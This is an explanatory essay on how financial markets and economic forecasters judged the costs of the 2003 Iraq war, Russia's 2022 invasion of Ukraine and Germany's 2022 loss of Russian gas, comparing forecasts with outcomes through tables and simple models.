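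A temporary $10 rise in the oil price could not explain a 15% fall in share prices, since the IMF's rule of thumb was that a $5 rise would cut American growth by 0.3 percentage points in the first year. Yields on 30-year government bonds also fell when war looked more likely, which the economists calculated would by itself have raised share prices by about 15%. They concluded that investors feared a fall in company profits that had little to do with oil. Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan, by contrast, doubted that the effect on the economy would be more than modest, according to *The Economic Costs of a War in Iraq*.

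Options on the S&P 500 help to explain the gap. Leigh and colleagues compared the distributions of future share prices implied by options on days when war looked likely with those on days when it did not, and inferred the effects of war from the difference. They found a 70% chance that war would reduce share prices by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a loss between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger loss. Using the midpoints of the first two ranges and 40% for the last gives an average loss of about 14%. The two worse ranges, which include outcomes such as a chemical attack on the United States or its allies, account for more than half of that average despite a combined chance of only 30%. Investors could therefore think a mild war most likely and still pay much less for shares.

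### How much of the market's movement was war

Roberto Rigobon and Brian Sack estimated the effect of war news without a probability of war at all. Rigobon and Sack (2003), in *The Effects of War Risk on U.S. Financial Markets*, picked 17 days between January and March 2003 when war news dominated trading, such as the day of Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations, and compared them with nearby days. They assumed that everything else affecting markets was equally variable on both sets of days, so that war news caused all of the additional variation. The response of one asset relative to another is then

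*d* = (increase in the covariance of the two) ÷ (increase in the variance of the first)

War news that lowered the two-year Treasury yield by a quarter of a percentage point also lowered the S&P 500 by nearly 4% and raised the price of oil for delivery a year later by 77 cents.

Over the ten weeks to 17 March, war news accounted for at least 20% of the variance in the S&P 500, 19% in oil and 63% in the ten-year Treasury yield. These figures are minimums because they leave out war news on ordinary days. Leigh and colleagues had found that the probability of war explained about 30% of the variation in shares over the preceding months. The two methods are quite different, but both show that war was a large influence and far from the only one.

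The two studies differ on gold. Rigobon and Sack found no significant effect on its price, which they took as a sign that investors were worried about the economy and not simply fleeing to safe assets. In the other study, shares in gold-mining companies rose by almost 5% for each 10-point rise in the probability of war.

### Why shares rose when war came

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. The S&P 500 had started to recover on 12 March, and by 21 March it was about 12% above its low. Shares have often fallen before a war and risen at the outbreak. The 2003 rally raises the question of whether the 15% estimate was wrong.

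Leigh and colleagues had partly anticipated the rise. If share prices already reflected an average loss of 15%, any war milder than average would raise them, and option prices implied a 70% chance of a rally of up to 15% in the three or four months after the war started. The 12% rally was within that range. This is only weak support for their forecast, because someone who thought shares were as likely to rise as to fall would have given the rally a 50% chance, and 70% is only 1.4 times that.

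Relief that uncertainty had ended, a popular explanation for the rally, could account for only a small rise in share prices. Most of a 12% rise would have to come from investors deciding that the worst outcomes had become less likely. Before the war, Leigh and colleagues estimated how much of the 15% was compensation for risk and how much was expected loss. With ordinary assumptions about investors' caution, risk accounted for 2 to 4 points, and even extreme caution brought it to only about 7.

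The timing of price moves suggests that investors were responding to how severe the war would be as well as how likely it was. On 17 March 2003, President Bush was preparing an ultimatum that made war almost certain, and the S&P 500 rose by about 3.5%. If only the probability of war mattered, shares should have fallen. Four days earlier, shares had risen by a similar amount when CNN reported that Iraqi forces might surrender before the fighting started. Expectations about severity kept moving prices after the war began. Two-year Treasury yields rose on 21 March, when investors thought the war would be short, and dropped on 24 March after a weekend of military setbacks.

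This is a problem for the estimate of 15%, because news that made war likelier, such as a breakdown of talks at the United Nations, may also have made investors expect a worse war. Suppose each 10-point rise in the probability of war came with news that added one percentage point to the expected loss. When the probability was 60%, that second effect would account for 0.6 × 10 = 6 of the 15 points, and the expected loss from war would be only about 9%.

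Rigobon and Sack similarly thought that the war risk they had measured was most closely related to uncertainty about timing and the chance of a long conflict. Leigh and colleagues also warned that investors might have been learning about the Bush administration's general foreign policy, and so about future wars as well as this one.

The economists returned to their estimate after the invasion. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) defends using prediction markets to estimate a policy's effects before a government adopts it. Summarizing an earlier version, Wolfers (2004) reported that the link between the contract and other markets had continued after the original sample ended. He added that the war had gone somewhat better than investors expected, and that the industries and countries most sensitive to war news had then recovered.

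The continued link is good evidence that the original correlation was not a coincidence of one autumn. The recovery is weaker evidence, because a rally for any reason would have produced a similar ranking of industries and countries. Before the war, the most sensitive industries included information technology and airlines, which lost about 4% for each 10-point rise in the probability of war, and technology shares usually rise more than others in any rally. Similarly, a national market's usual sensitivity to world share prices explained much of its response to war news.

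Fear of war was almost certainly lowering share prices in early 2003, but a discount of around 10% would fit the evidence as well as 15%. Wolfers also noted that the case was unusually well suited to this method. Few conflicts offer both a single yes-or-no question that dominates the news for months and a liquid market in every asset likely to lose value.

### What share prices left out

The forecasts for oil in later years were less accurate. Before the war, the media owner Rupert Murdoch predicted that its greatest benefit to the world economy would be oil at $20 a barrel. The think tank's scenario for an easy victory had oil at $22 in 2004. The invasion was quick and few oilfields burned, yet oil averaged about $30 in 2003 and about $40 in 2004. The 2004 average was roughly what the scenario of a regional catastrophe had predicted. Attacks on Iraqi pipelines and fast-growing demand in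 China both contributed, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

In late 2002 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published a range for the war's cost to the American government over the decade to 2012, in *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq*.

| Cost to the United States, billions of dollars | Quick victory | Long and difficult war |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 50 | 140 |
| Occupation, rebuilding and aid | 106 | 615 |
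| Oil market | −40 | 778 |
| Wider economy | −17 | 391 |
| Total | 99 | 1,924 |

Most other official and academic estimates covered only the fighting. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of removing Saddam Hussein at $22 billion to $29 billion, and the Democratic staff of the House Budget Committee put it at $31 billion to $60 billion. Both left out the cost of rebuilding. American troops stayed until 2011, and by 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion for the war, slightly more than the $755 billion in the first two rows of Nordhaus's difficult case. The official figures were too low mainly because they stopped at the invasion, whereas Nordhaus had seen that the occupation could cost several times as much as the fighting.

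Investors who bought shares in March 2003 could be right about the market even if they badly misjudged how long the war would last, because a share index reflects the profits of listed companies. Government borrowing of $800 billion over a decade reduces those profits slightly, if at all, and some of the money goes to defence contractors. Leigh and colleagues said their method captured little of the war's effect on the budget and none of its effects on Iraqis. About 4,500 American military personnel died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, and the Iraq Body Count project documented more than 100,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians in the same years.

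## Russia, 2022: the invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after almost four months of public warnings. Within days the United States, the European Union and their allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves and began to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. Forecasting websites had been estimating the chance of an invasion for weeks, and most of their users thought it likely by the time it happened. After the invasion, forecasters expected Kyiv to fall and Russia's economy to shrink by about a tenth, but neither happened.

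### The chance of an invasion

Newspapers reported unusual Russian troop movements near Ukraine from late October 2021. Over the following months, people estimated the chance of an invasion on three forecasting platforms: Metaculus, which combines volunteers' forecasts; Manifold, where users bet play money; and INFER, which the American government largely funded. Clay Graubard, a student who ran a forecasting website, made a separate estimate.

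| Date in 2022 | Forecaster | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 January | Graubard | 62% |
| 31 January | Metaculus | 44% |
| Start of February | Graubard | 88% |
| 2 February | Metaculus | 49% |
| 14 February | Manifold | 36% |
| Week before the invasion | Metaculus, median user | 79% |
| Week before the invasion | Metaculus, weighted by users' records | 65% |
| February, last forecast | INFER | 89% |

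The early Metaculus figures and the Manifold figure come from Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Ukraine Warcasting*, and the later Metaculus figures come from a post by Dempsey, who worked at Metaculus. The INFER figure comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archived question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021). Small differences between rows mean little because the questions had different deadlines and definitions. For example, INFER counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered Ukraine.

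Superforecasters, the forecasters with the best records in scored tournaments, did not stand out. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus looked better, though the wording of the questions may explain the difference. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, told the podcast 80,000 Hours (2022) that in January he had thought an invasion unlikely because it would be a strategic blunder. He called this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see their interests as you would. Graubard said on the same podcast that he spent up to nine hours a day on the question. He lowered his estimate in January while Russia and the United States held serious talks, and raised it when the talks failed.

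In early February, Graubard's 88% forecast of an invasion had a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while Metaculus's 49% had a score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50%. But Graubard's probability was only 1.8 times Metaculus's, so this one event is weak evidence that Graubard is the better forecaster. Metaculus also gave extra weight to users with good records, which usually makes its forecasts more accurate but made its forecast worse in the week before the invasion.

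### What Russian share prices implied

Some investors appeared worried about Russia by mid-January. *Assessing Macro Risks To Markets* (2022) reported that the cost of insuring Russian government debt had risen and that Russian shares had fallen despite rising oil prices. But on 28 January, Kudrin (2022) dismissed talk of a scheduled invasion as "noise" in *Russia*, a research firm's note to clients. Funds that held Russian shares also took in more money than usual before the invasion, according to The Irish Times' *Stocktake*.

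On 24 February the main Moscow share index lost a third of its value, its largest one-day fall ever, according to BOFIT's *Ruble and stock markets tumble on Russia’s February 24 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a Bank of Finland bulletin. The index had already fallen by about 28% from its October 2021 record. If fear of war caused all of that earlier fall, and peace would have returned the index to its record, then investors were giving war a probability of about 54% on the eve of the invasion. With the record set at 100, the index stood at 72 before the invasion and 48 after it, so 28 of the 52 points lost to war were already priced in.

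This rough estimate of 54% is close to the Metaculus figure for early February and well below the one for the final week. It is too high if the worldwide fall in shares in January explains part of the earlier drop in Moscow. The calculation also ignores differences in the size of the war investors expected. Vladimir Putin had ordered troops into the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine on 21 February, and some investors probably expected the army to stop there, so some of the fall on 24 February reflected surprise at the size of the attack. As in 1914, prices soon stopped being informative, because the Moscow exchange suspended share trading on 28 February.

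A statistical method can find signs of the coming war in Russian share prices, but only with hindsight. *An early warning system for emerging markets* (2024) identified two changes in how Russian shares behaved, about three months and one month before the invasion. The researchers chose this example knowing when the war began, and an investor in January 2022 would not have known whether the signal was a false alarm.

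### A war that lasted longer than expected

The course of the war surprised far more people than its outbreak did. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an analytic failure in which leading experts misjudged the strength of the two armies and were very confident in their judgements.

Forecasting websites made the same mistake. On the first day of the invasion, Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%. A few days later, after Ukraine had resisted strongly, the figure was still 69%, and Manifold gave 54% on a similar question. Metaculus also gave a 71% chance that Russia would take at least three of six big Ukrainian cities by 1 June. Russia took two, Kherson and Mariupol. The last three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.50, all worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, although they are so closely related that they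 amount to little more than one test.

Correctly predicting whether Russia would attack did not seem to help forecasters predict how the attack would go. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that Putin would not try. The commentator Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February, well above Metaculus, but expected little resistance. He reasoned about the war that Russia cared more about Ukraine than the United States did, which is also a good reason to expect an invasion.

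Investors changed their assessment of the war about a week after the invasion. Christopher Neely, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in *Financial market reactions to the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) that wheat prices rose 14% in the first week of the war and were up 45% by the end of the second. Shares and oil followed a similar pattern. Neely infers that investors at first expected a short war and weak sanctions.

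### The rouble's fall and recovery

The rouble fell faster than any forecast of Russian output did. A dollar cost 77 roubles on 18 February (The Moscow Times, *Donbas Evacuation Pushes Russian Markets Into the Red*, 2022) and 135 at the rouble's low point in March (*Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices*, 2024). The rouble had lost more than 40% of its value. Sanctions prevented the central bank from selling its reserves to support the currency, and frightened savers were emptying their bank accounts.

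The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. The authorities ordered exporters to exchange 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles, and limited how much foreign currency people could withdraw. By late June the rouble was stronger than before the invasion, at fewer than 55 to the dollar. In July the central bank cut its rate to 8%.

Neely considers the recovered exchange rate meaningless because the controls stopped people from selling roubles freely. The rate was a poor measure of confidence in Russia, but the rouble also recovered because Russia was still earning dollars and euros from oil and gas while its imports had collapsed. The emergency measures also stopped the run on the banks, which forecasters in March could not have taken for granted.

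### Forecasts of Russian output

Many forecasters published their first estimates while the rouble was near its low. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's GDP expected to drop 8-15% in 2022 on Ukraine invasion* collected several. One of the gloomiest came from Hilgenstock and Ribakova (2022), in *Russia*, a note for the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large banks. They expected GDP to fall 15% in 2022 because households would spend less, investment would drop, and more than 400 foreign companies were leaving or cutting back even where sanctions did not require it. They expected this and a further fall in 2023 to wipe out about fifteen years of growth.

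| Date | Source of forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | IMF, before the invasion | +2.8% | +2.1% |
| 23 March | IIF | −15% | −3% |
| 28 March | Bank of Finland | about −10% | no figure |
| 10 April | World Bank | −11.2% | +0.6% |
| 19 April | IMF | −8.5% | −2.3% |
| 29 April | Russia's central bank | −8% to −10% | 0% to −3% |
| June | IIF | −15% | −3% |
| October | IMF | −3.4% | −2.3% |
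| **Actual, first published** | | **−2.1%** | **+3.6%** |
| **Actual, as revised by February 2025** | | **−1.4%** | **+4.1%** |

The IMF's first two forecasts are in Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022*, and its third is in Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF continues to refrain from macroeconomic forecasts for Ukraine for 2023*. The World Bank's figures are in bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s economy to shrink by 11.2%, Ukraine’s by 45%, says World Bank* (2022), the Bank of Finland's are in BOFIT (2022), and the IIF's June figures are in a Reuters report.

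The IMF's April forecast overestimated the impact on Russia's economy by a factor of almost three. In January the IMF had expected growth of 2.8%, and in April it forecast a fall of 8.5%, which implied an impact of 11.3 percentage points. The economy actually shrank by 1.4%, which was 4.2 points below the January forecast. The forecast fall was six times the actual one, but that comparison leaves out the growth expected before the invasion.

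The error grew in the second year. The April forecasts implied that by 2023 Russian output would be about 15% lower than the IMF had expected before the war, but it was about 2% lower. In October 2022, with months of data on the sanctions, the IMF still expected output to fall a further 2.3% in 2023, but it rose by 4.1%.

Forecasters misjudged the impact of the sanctions, not just their severity. In April 2022 the IMF assumed that further sanctions would spare Russian energy, and bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia’s growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022* reported a warning that the economic contraction could double if energy was sanctioned too. The European Union then banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude in December 2022 and of refined fuels in February 2023. Sanctions in 2023 were therefore tougher than the IMF had assumed, yet Russia's economy grew that year.

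Russia's central bank was about as gloomy as the IMF in April, and Prospect's *How badly are sanctions harming Russia’s economy* describes a leaked Russian finance ministry study that warned of a 12% fall. Wishful thinking in the West is therefore not a good explanation for the gloomy forecasts either.

### Why the fall was small

The sanctions of early 2022 mostly spared Russia's most important exports, oil and gas. The war had raised their prices, so Russia earned more from them even as its customers tried to buy less. Oil and gas made up 18.0% of Russian output in 2022, up from 17.6% a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Rosstat confirms 3.6% Russian GDP growth estimate for 2023*. Russia could also easily redirect crude oil tankers from Europe to India and China, whose refiners bought the oil at a discount. Gas moves mostly through pipelines, so Russia could not redirect most of the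 gas it had sold to Europe.

Trade in other goods also adapted, as Russian importers brought in Western products through countries such as Turkey and Kazakhstan, and Chinese companies replaced some of the firms that had left. Hilgenstock and Ribakova had expected domestic companies to take over some of the departing firms' business, but thought the exits would permanently weaken important industries.

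The largest error was on investment, which the World Bank had predicted would fall by 16.9% in 2022. Official figures show that it rose by 6.7%. Some of the rise came from companies replacing lost suppliers and equipment, and some from the state's orders for the war. Retail and wholesale trade did suffer about as much as the gloomy forecasts implied, with sales 19.3% lower in the third quarter of 2022 than a year before (BOFIT, 2022), but construction and farm output rose.

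Government spending did more to support Russia's economy as the war went on. Firstpost's *In 2022, Russian economy shrank by 1.2 per cent* attributes the strong recovery of 2023 to this spending, particularly on military production. Few forecasters in spring 2022 expected the war to last for years, so they had little reason to include years of war spending, which raised Russian growth, at least at first. Underestimating the war's severity therefore helped lead them to underestimate Russian output.

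### How far to trust the growth

Official Russian figures may be unreliable. Rosstat, the state statistics agency, first estimated that output fell 2.1% in 2022. At the end of 2023 it revised the fall to 1.2% and doubled its estimate of investment growth (Gavrilenkov, *An upward 2021-2022 GDP revision by Rosstat*, 2024). It later settled on a fall of 1.4% (Interfax, *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023*, 2025). Underestimating inflation by one percentage point also raises reported real growth by about a point, and prices are hard to measure when the state is buying new kinds of weapons.

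But errors of this kind are too small to explain the gap between the forecasts and the reported figures. The IMF's April forecasts would have been right only if Rosstat had overstated output by about 8% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. An agency willing to do that would probably not have published a 19.3% drop in trade.

A better objection is that output is a poor measure of what the war cost Russians. National accounts value a shell at what the government pays for it, although it makes nobody better off. Output was about 8% higher in 2025 than in 2021, which is what growth of 2% a year would have produced, but much of the increase went to the war. Hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and the army recruited hundreds of thousands more.

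Growth has since slowed from 4.3% in 2024, when Reuters described the economy as overheated, with inflation above 10%. It was 1.0% in 2025, according to Interfax's *Rosstat confirms estimate that Russia's GDP grew 1.0% in 2025* (2026). Output in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.2% lower than a year before. Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian economy growth slows to 1 percent in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of 1.3% in the second quarter and 1.0% in the third, and attributes the slowdown to inflation, a shortage of workers and weak private investment. Kommersant's *Рост ВВП в сентябре замедлился до 0,5% год к году* (2026) gives the economy ministry's estimate of 0.6% growth for the first nine months.

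Hilgenstock and Ribakova wrote in 2022 that the long-term damage would probably be worse than the immediate damage. The slowdown is some evidence for their prediction, but it does not show that sanctions were the cause. The central bank had raised interest rates to their highest level in more than 20 years to control inflation, and the higher rates would have slowed growth even without sanctions.

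### Oil: the warnings and the price cap

Oil prices rose about 35% between 21 February and 8 March 2022 and then fell back. In March the International Energy Agency warned that the market could lose 3 million barrels a day of Russian oil from April because buyers were avoiding it. Russian output fell by roughly 1 million barrels a day in April, but most of that loss had been recovered by the summer. Over the full year, Russian exports of crude and fuels stayed close to their prewar level.

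Neely lists several possible reasons for the reversal in March. Traders may have overreacted, or they may have priced in a European embargo that did not come until much later. They may also not have foreseen how much oil governments would sell from emergency stocks. On 31 March the United States announced the release of 180 million barrels over about six months. This is about 1 mb/d, a third of the loss the agency feared.

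The most extreme oil price figure came in July 2022, when JPMorgan analysts wrote that oil could reach $380 a barrel if Russia cut output by 5 mb/d in retaliation for a proposed cap on the price of its oil. In *Requiem for $200 Oil*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) calls this a forecast and argues that such fears led Western governments to hold back from blockading Russian oil. But the $380 figure was a scenario that depended on a cut Russia never made, so it was never tested.

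The assumptions behind the $380 figure can still be checked. Oil cost about $110 at the time, and 5 mb/d was about 5% of world supply. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.15, which Brooks takes from academic studies, the price has to rise by about a third, to around $150, to cut demand by 5%. A price of $380 implies an elasticity of about 0.02, which means buyers hardly respond to price. That may be true for a few days or weeks but is unlikely for longer. Brooks adds that the much larger loss of oil in 2026 never pushed prices above about $125 for long.

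From December 2022, the G7 countries and their allies allowed their shipping companies and insurers to handle Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. This price cap was meant to keep the oil flowing while reducing what Russia earned from it. In a *Fortune* article, *Energy analysts have been making gaseous calls since Russia invaded Ukraine*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) of the Yale School of Management wrote that the cap had achieved both aims and accused energy analysts of groupthink. Oil had fallen from $140 to about $70 a barrel, while the average Wall Street forecast for 2023 was above $100. Europe had also got through the winter without the Russian gas it used to buy.

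Sonnenfeld and Tian were right that forecasts were too high. Brent averaged about $82 in 2023, at least $18 below the typical forecast. But their comparison exaggerates the error, because the $140 peak lasted only hours and Brent's annual average fell only from about $100 in 2022 to $82. Analysts were also right to be wary of a further rise. Sonnenfeld and Tian played down a new output cut by Saudi Arabia and its partners, but after Saudi Arabia cut further, Brent passed $95 in September 2023.

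Sonnenfeld and Tian's case for the price cap is only partly convincing. Russia's export volumes held up, and its government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter in 2023. But Brent had already dropped to around $80 before the cap took effect, and lower world prices would have reduced Russia's revenue anyway. Russian crude sold at a large discount in early 2023, but by the second half of the year it was often selling above the $60 cap, as Russia used more tankers and insurers outside the G7's reach. Sonnenfeld and Tian were also less sceptical of bad news about Russia, and had argued in July 2022 that its economy was imploding.

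### Share prices and distance from the war

On the day of the invasion, European shares fell by almost 4% and Asian shares by 2% to 3%, while American shares rose, according to PostFinance's *Russian invasion of Ukraine*. *Heterogeneous impacts of wars on global equity markets*, an event study of 47 national share indexes, found significantly negative abnormal returns in 33 of them on the first day. Indexes in countries that traded more did worse that day. Many indexes recovered some of the loss the next day, and over the following days those in oil and gas exporters such as Norway, Qatar and Saudi Arabia did better than expected.

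*Proximity to War* (2022), by the economist Jonathan Federle and co-authors, found a "proximity penalty", in which share prices fell further the closer companies and countries were to Ukraine. Countries near Ukraine traded more with Russia and depended more on its gas, which could explain the penalty, but they also had more reason to fear that the war would spread to them. If that fear explains part of the penalty, share prices partly reflected a loss that had not happened, much as American share prices did before the invasion of Iraq.

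Neely's comparison suggests that trade and energy affected European stocks more than fear of the war did. European indexes lost 6% to 10% relative to the S&P 500 between 14 February and the end of March. The indexes of Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, which border Russia, did not do appreciably worse than those of France and Germany. But three small markets are weak evidence, and Germany's heavy use of Russian gas may have lowered its index enough to hide the effect of being close to the fighting.

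### Ukraine's own losses

The damage to Ukraine's economy was far greater. In March the IMF projected that its output would fall by 10% to 35% in 2022. In April the World Bank forecast a fall of 45.1% (Touitou, 2022, *World Bank Warns of Bleak Economic Outlook for Ukraine, Russia*). Nine days later the IMF forecast a 35% fall, which it said was in line with a study of earlier severe wars (Interfax, 2022, *IMF forecasts decline in Ukraine's GDP by 35%*). Output actually fell by about 29%.

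Both institutions were too pessimistic about Ukraine, but the IMF was off by only about a fifth, and its forecast for Ukraine was much better than its forecast for Russia. This is probably partly because economists had records of how fighting on a country's own territory affects its output, but no comparable case of sanctions on this scale against so large an exporter of oil and gas.

The figure of 29% also understates the loss, because output measures what an economy produces in a year and leaves out the homes, power stations and factories that the war destroyed. In February 2025 the World Bank, the United Nations, the European Commission and the Ukrainian government estimated that rebuilding would cost $524 billion over ten years, about 2.8 times Ukraine's annual output. The 29% figure also leaves out the tens of thousands of people killed and the millions who fled abroad.

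## Germany, 2022: the forecast cost of losing Russian gas

In 2021 Germany bought about half of its natural gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal of its own for importing gas by ship. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the German government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian gas, and Russia could stop selling it at any time. Economists, companies and trade unions published estimates of the damage months before the gas stopped. These ranged from less than 1% of a year's output to more than 12%.

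### A forecast of 0.5% to 3%

On 7 March 2022, eleven days after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that losing all Russian energy imports at once would leave German output 0.5% to 3% lower over the following year than if the imports had continued.

The forecast concentrated on gas because it assumed that Germany could replace Russian oil and coal from other countries. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas, and the forecast assumed that other suppliers could quickly add only 5% of the usual total, which left a shortfall of 50%. Power stations could save 20% of the total by burning coal instead. Households, offices and factories would have to cover the remaining 30% by using less gas.

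The economists estimated the cost of this with two models. A detailed model of trade among 30 industries in 40 countries gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3%, partly because German firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make. A simpler model, which treats the whole economy as a single producer, gave 2.2%. They rounded the higher figure up to 3% to allow for effects that both models left out, such as a general fall in consumer spending.

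### How a small number decides the answer

The simple model shows why the published estimates differed so much. Suppose an economy spends 1% of its income on gas, roughly the German share before the crisis, and then loses 30% of its supply. Its output, as a fraction of the original level, is

*Y* = [*a* × *g*^(−*k*) + (1 − *a*)]^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

Here *a* is the share of spending that goes on gas (0.01) and *g* is the fraction of the gas that remains (0.7). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other things can replace gas. If σ is 0.1, a 10% rise in the relative price of gas cuts gas use by about 1%. Then *k* is 9 and 0.7^(−9) is 24.8, so the bracket equals 0.248 + 0.99 = 1.238. Raising this to the power −1/9 gives 0.977, a loss of 2.3%.

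| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if gas falls 20% | Output lost if gas falls 30% | Share of spending on gas after a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 90% |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 100% |

When the elasticity is zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so output falls by the same percentage as the gas supply, however little the economy spends on gas. Many company executives described their factories this way, and some were probably right. But the elasticity is higher for a whole economy than for a single factory, because customers can switch to products that need less gas or buy them from abroad.

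Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), two of whom had helped write the original forecast, later reviewed the debate in *The Power of Substitution*. They stress that raising the elasticity from 0 to just 0.05 shrinks the loss from 20% to 2.7%. That is true when the gas supply falls by 20%, but with the 30% shortfall in the original forecast, an elasticity of 0.05 still means a loss of 11%. Most of the gap between the reassuring and catastrophic forecasts therefore depends on whether the elasticity is 0.1 or 0.05.

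Statistical studies can hardly settle such a small difference. Bachmann and colleagues used a short-run elasticity of 0.1 to be cautious, since most of the studies they cited put it between 0.15 and 0.25. But those studies measured responses to ordinary price changes, not to the sudden loss of a third of the supply.

A better argument against very low elasticities is that they imply implausibly high spending on gas. At an elasticity of 0.05, Germans would spend 90% of their income on it, and they would surely find alternatives long before that. Even the 20% implied by an elasticity of 0.1 looks too high, so the 2.3% loss was probably a pessimistic result for this model.

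### Forecasts of collapse

Chancellor Olaf Scholz rejected the analysis on television on 27 March, calling it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that did not work. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that losing Russian gas could cause the worst crisis since the Second World War. Michael Hüther, head of an industry-funded think tank, spoke of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed.

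| Source of forecast | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | 0.5% to 3% |
| IMF staff | up to 3% |
| Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | 5.1% |
| IMK, a think tank financed by trade unions | 6% |
| Tom Krebs, for the trade union federation | 5.2% to 12% |
| Prognos, for a business association | 12.7% |

Moll and colleagues argue that lobbies paid for extreme estimates to make the subject look too uncertain to act on. But independent economists also warned of large losses. A paper by several members of the government's Council of Economic Experts, published by the Frankfurt institute IMFS, concluded that losing all Russian energy could reduce output about as much as the financial crisis or the pandemic did.

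Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, set out the reasoning behind the larger figures in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (2022). He assumed a gas shortfall of 32% before any savings. Bachmann and colleagues had assumed 50%, partly because they expected less gas from other countries. In Krebs's scenario, power stations and buildings would absorb just over half of the shortfall, and industry would have to cut its gas use by 53%. Chemical plants, glassworks and other heavy users could hardly replace gas in the short run, so their lost production would directly reduce national output by 1.6%.

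Other factories needed those products, and Krebs thought they could not quickly import them. Krebs therefore multiplied the direct loss by between 2 and 5, which gave a loss of 3.2% to 8%, and added 2 to 4 points for falling demand. In a milder scenario, with more gas from elsewhere, industry had to cut its gas use by 33% and the estimated total loss was 3.2% to 7%.

The 12% was the top of the range for the harsher scenario, although Moll and colleagues describe it as Krebs's prediction. Krebs expected a smaller gas shortage than Bachmann and colleagues did, but a much larger loss of output. They disagreed mainly about whether lost production of chemicals and glass would halt other industries.

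### What happened when the gas stopped

In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main gas pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity. It later cut the flow to about 20%, then stopped it on 31 August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later. The European wholesale gas price, which had been below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021, passed €300 in late August and then fell quickly.

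Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. German output still grew by almost 2% in 2022, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year and by 0.9% in 2023, according to official figures as revised in 2025.

Production in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but other industries declined only slightly in the first year. Energy-intensive industries make up about 16% of industrial production, and manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the economy, so the fall directly reduced national output by roughly 0.8%. Krebs estimated this direct loss fairly well, at 0.6% in one scenario and 1.6% in the other, and the main mistake was the multiplier.

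BASF is an example of why the damage did not spread. It cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main site in Ludwigshafen and supplied customers from plants in the United States and elsewhere. By July 2022 it was telling investors that the site could keep running on half its usual maximum gas demand.

The simple model also looks good in retrospect. At the peak, gas took about 4% of German spending, up from 1%. That rise after a 20% cut in gas use implies an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of about 0.5% of output. With the same elasticity, a 30% cut would have reduced output by about 1.3%. These figures are rough because people also used less gas because of warmer weather and a sense of civic duty, not only because of high prices.

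*Sudden Stop* (2024), a statistical study of the German gas market, also found large and lasting effects on prices but moderate effects on output. James Hamilton, whose research linked oil shocks to American recessions, judged the 2022 forecast largely correct in a published comment on Moll and colleagues. But he noted that the simple model rules out a recession by assuming that all workers and factories stay in use. Bachmann and colleagues had relied on governments and central banks to prevent a recession, although inflation left little room for stimulus in 2022.

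### How much was luck

Critics of the optimistic forecast object that Bachmann and colleagues considered an immediate stop, while Russian gas actually kept flowing until late summer and helped to fill Germany's stores. Moll and colleagues calculated that with an embargo from 1 April, Germany would still have had about 60 terawatt-hours of gas in storage at the end of the winter, or about 25% of its storage capacity. It actually had about 160 terawatt-hours left, after importing about 100 from Russia between April and August.

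This calculation assumes that consumption and all other imports would not have changed. An April embargo would probably have pushed prices up sooner, raising the cost but also reducing consumption. Germany would therefore probably not have run out of gas, but the calculation does not show how much more the earlier embargo would have cost.

Mild weather explains little of the saving. The winter of 2022–23 was slightly colder than the previous four winters on average. Moll and colleagues compared 2022 with the long-term warming trend and found that weather accounted for 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved that year. Germany also had bad luck. Faults at French nuclear plants and a drought that reduced hydropower forced European power stations to burn more gas, and a fire closed a large American gas export plant for eight months.

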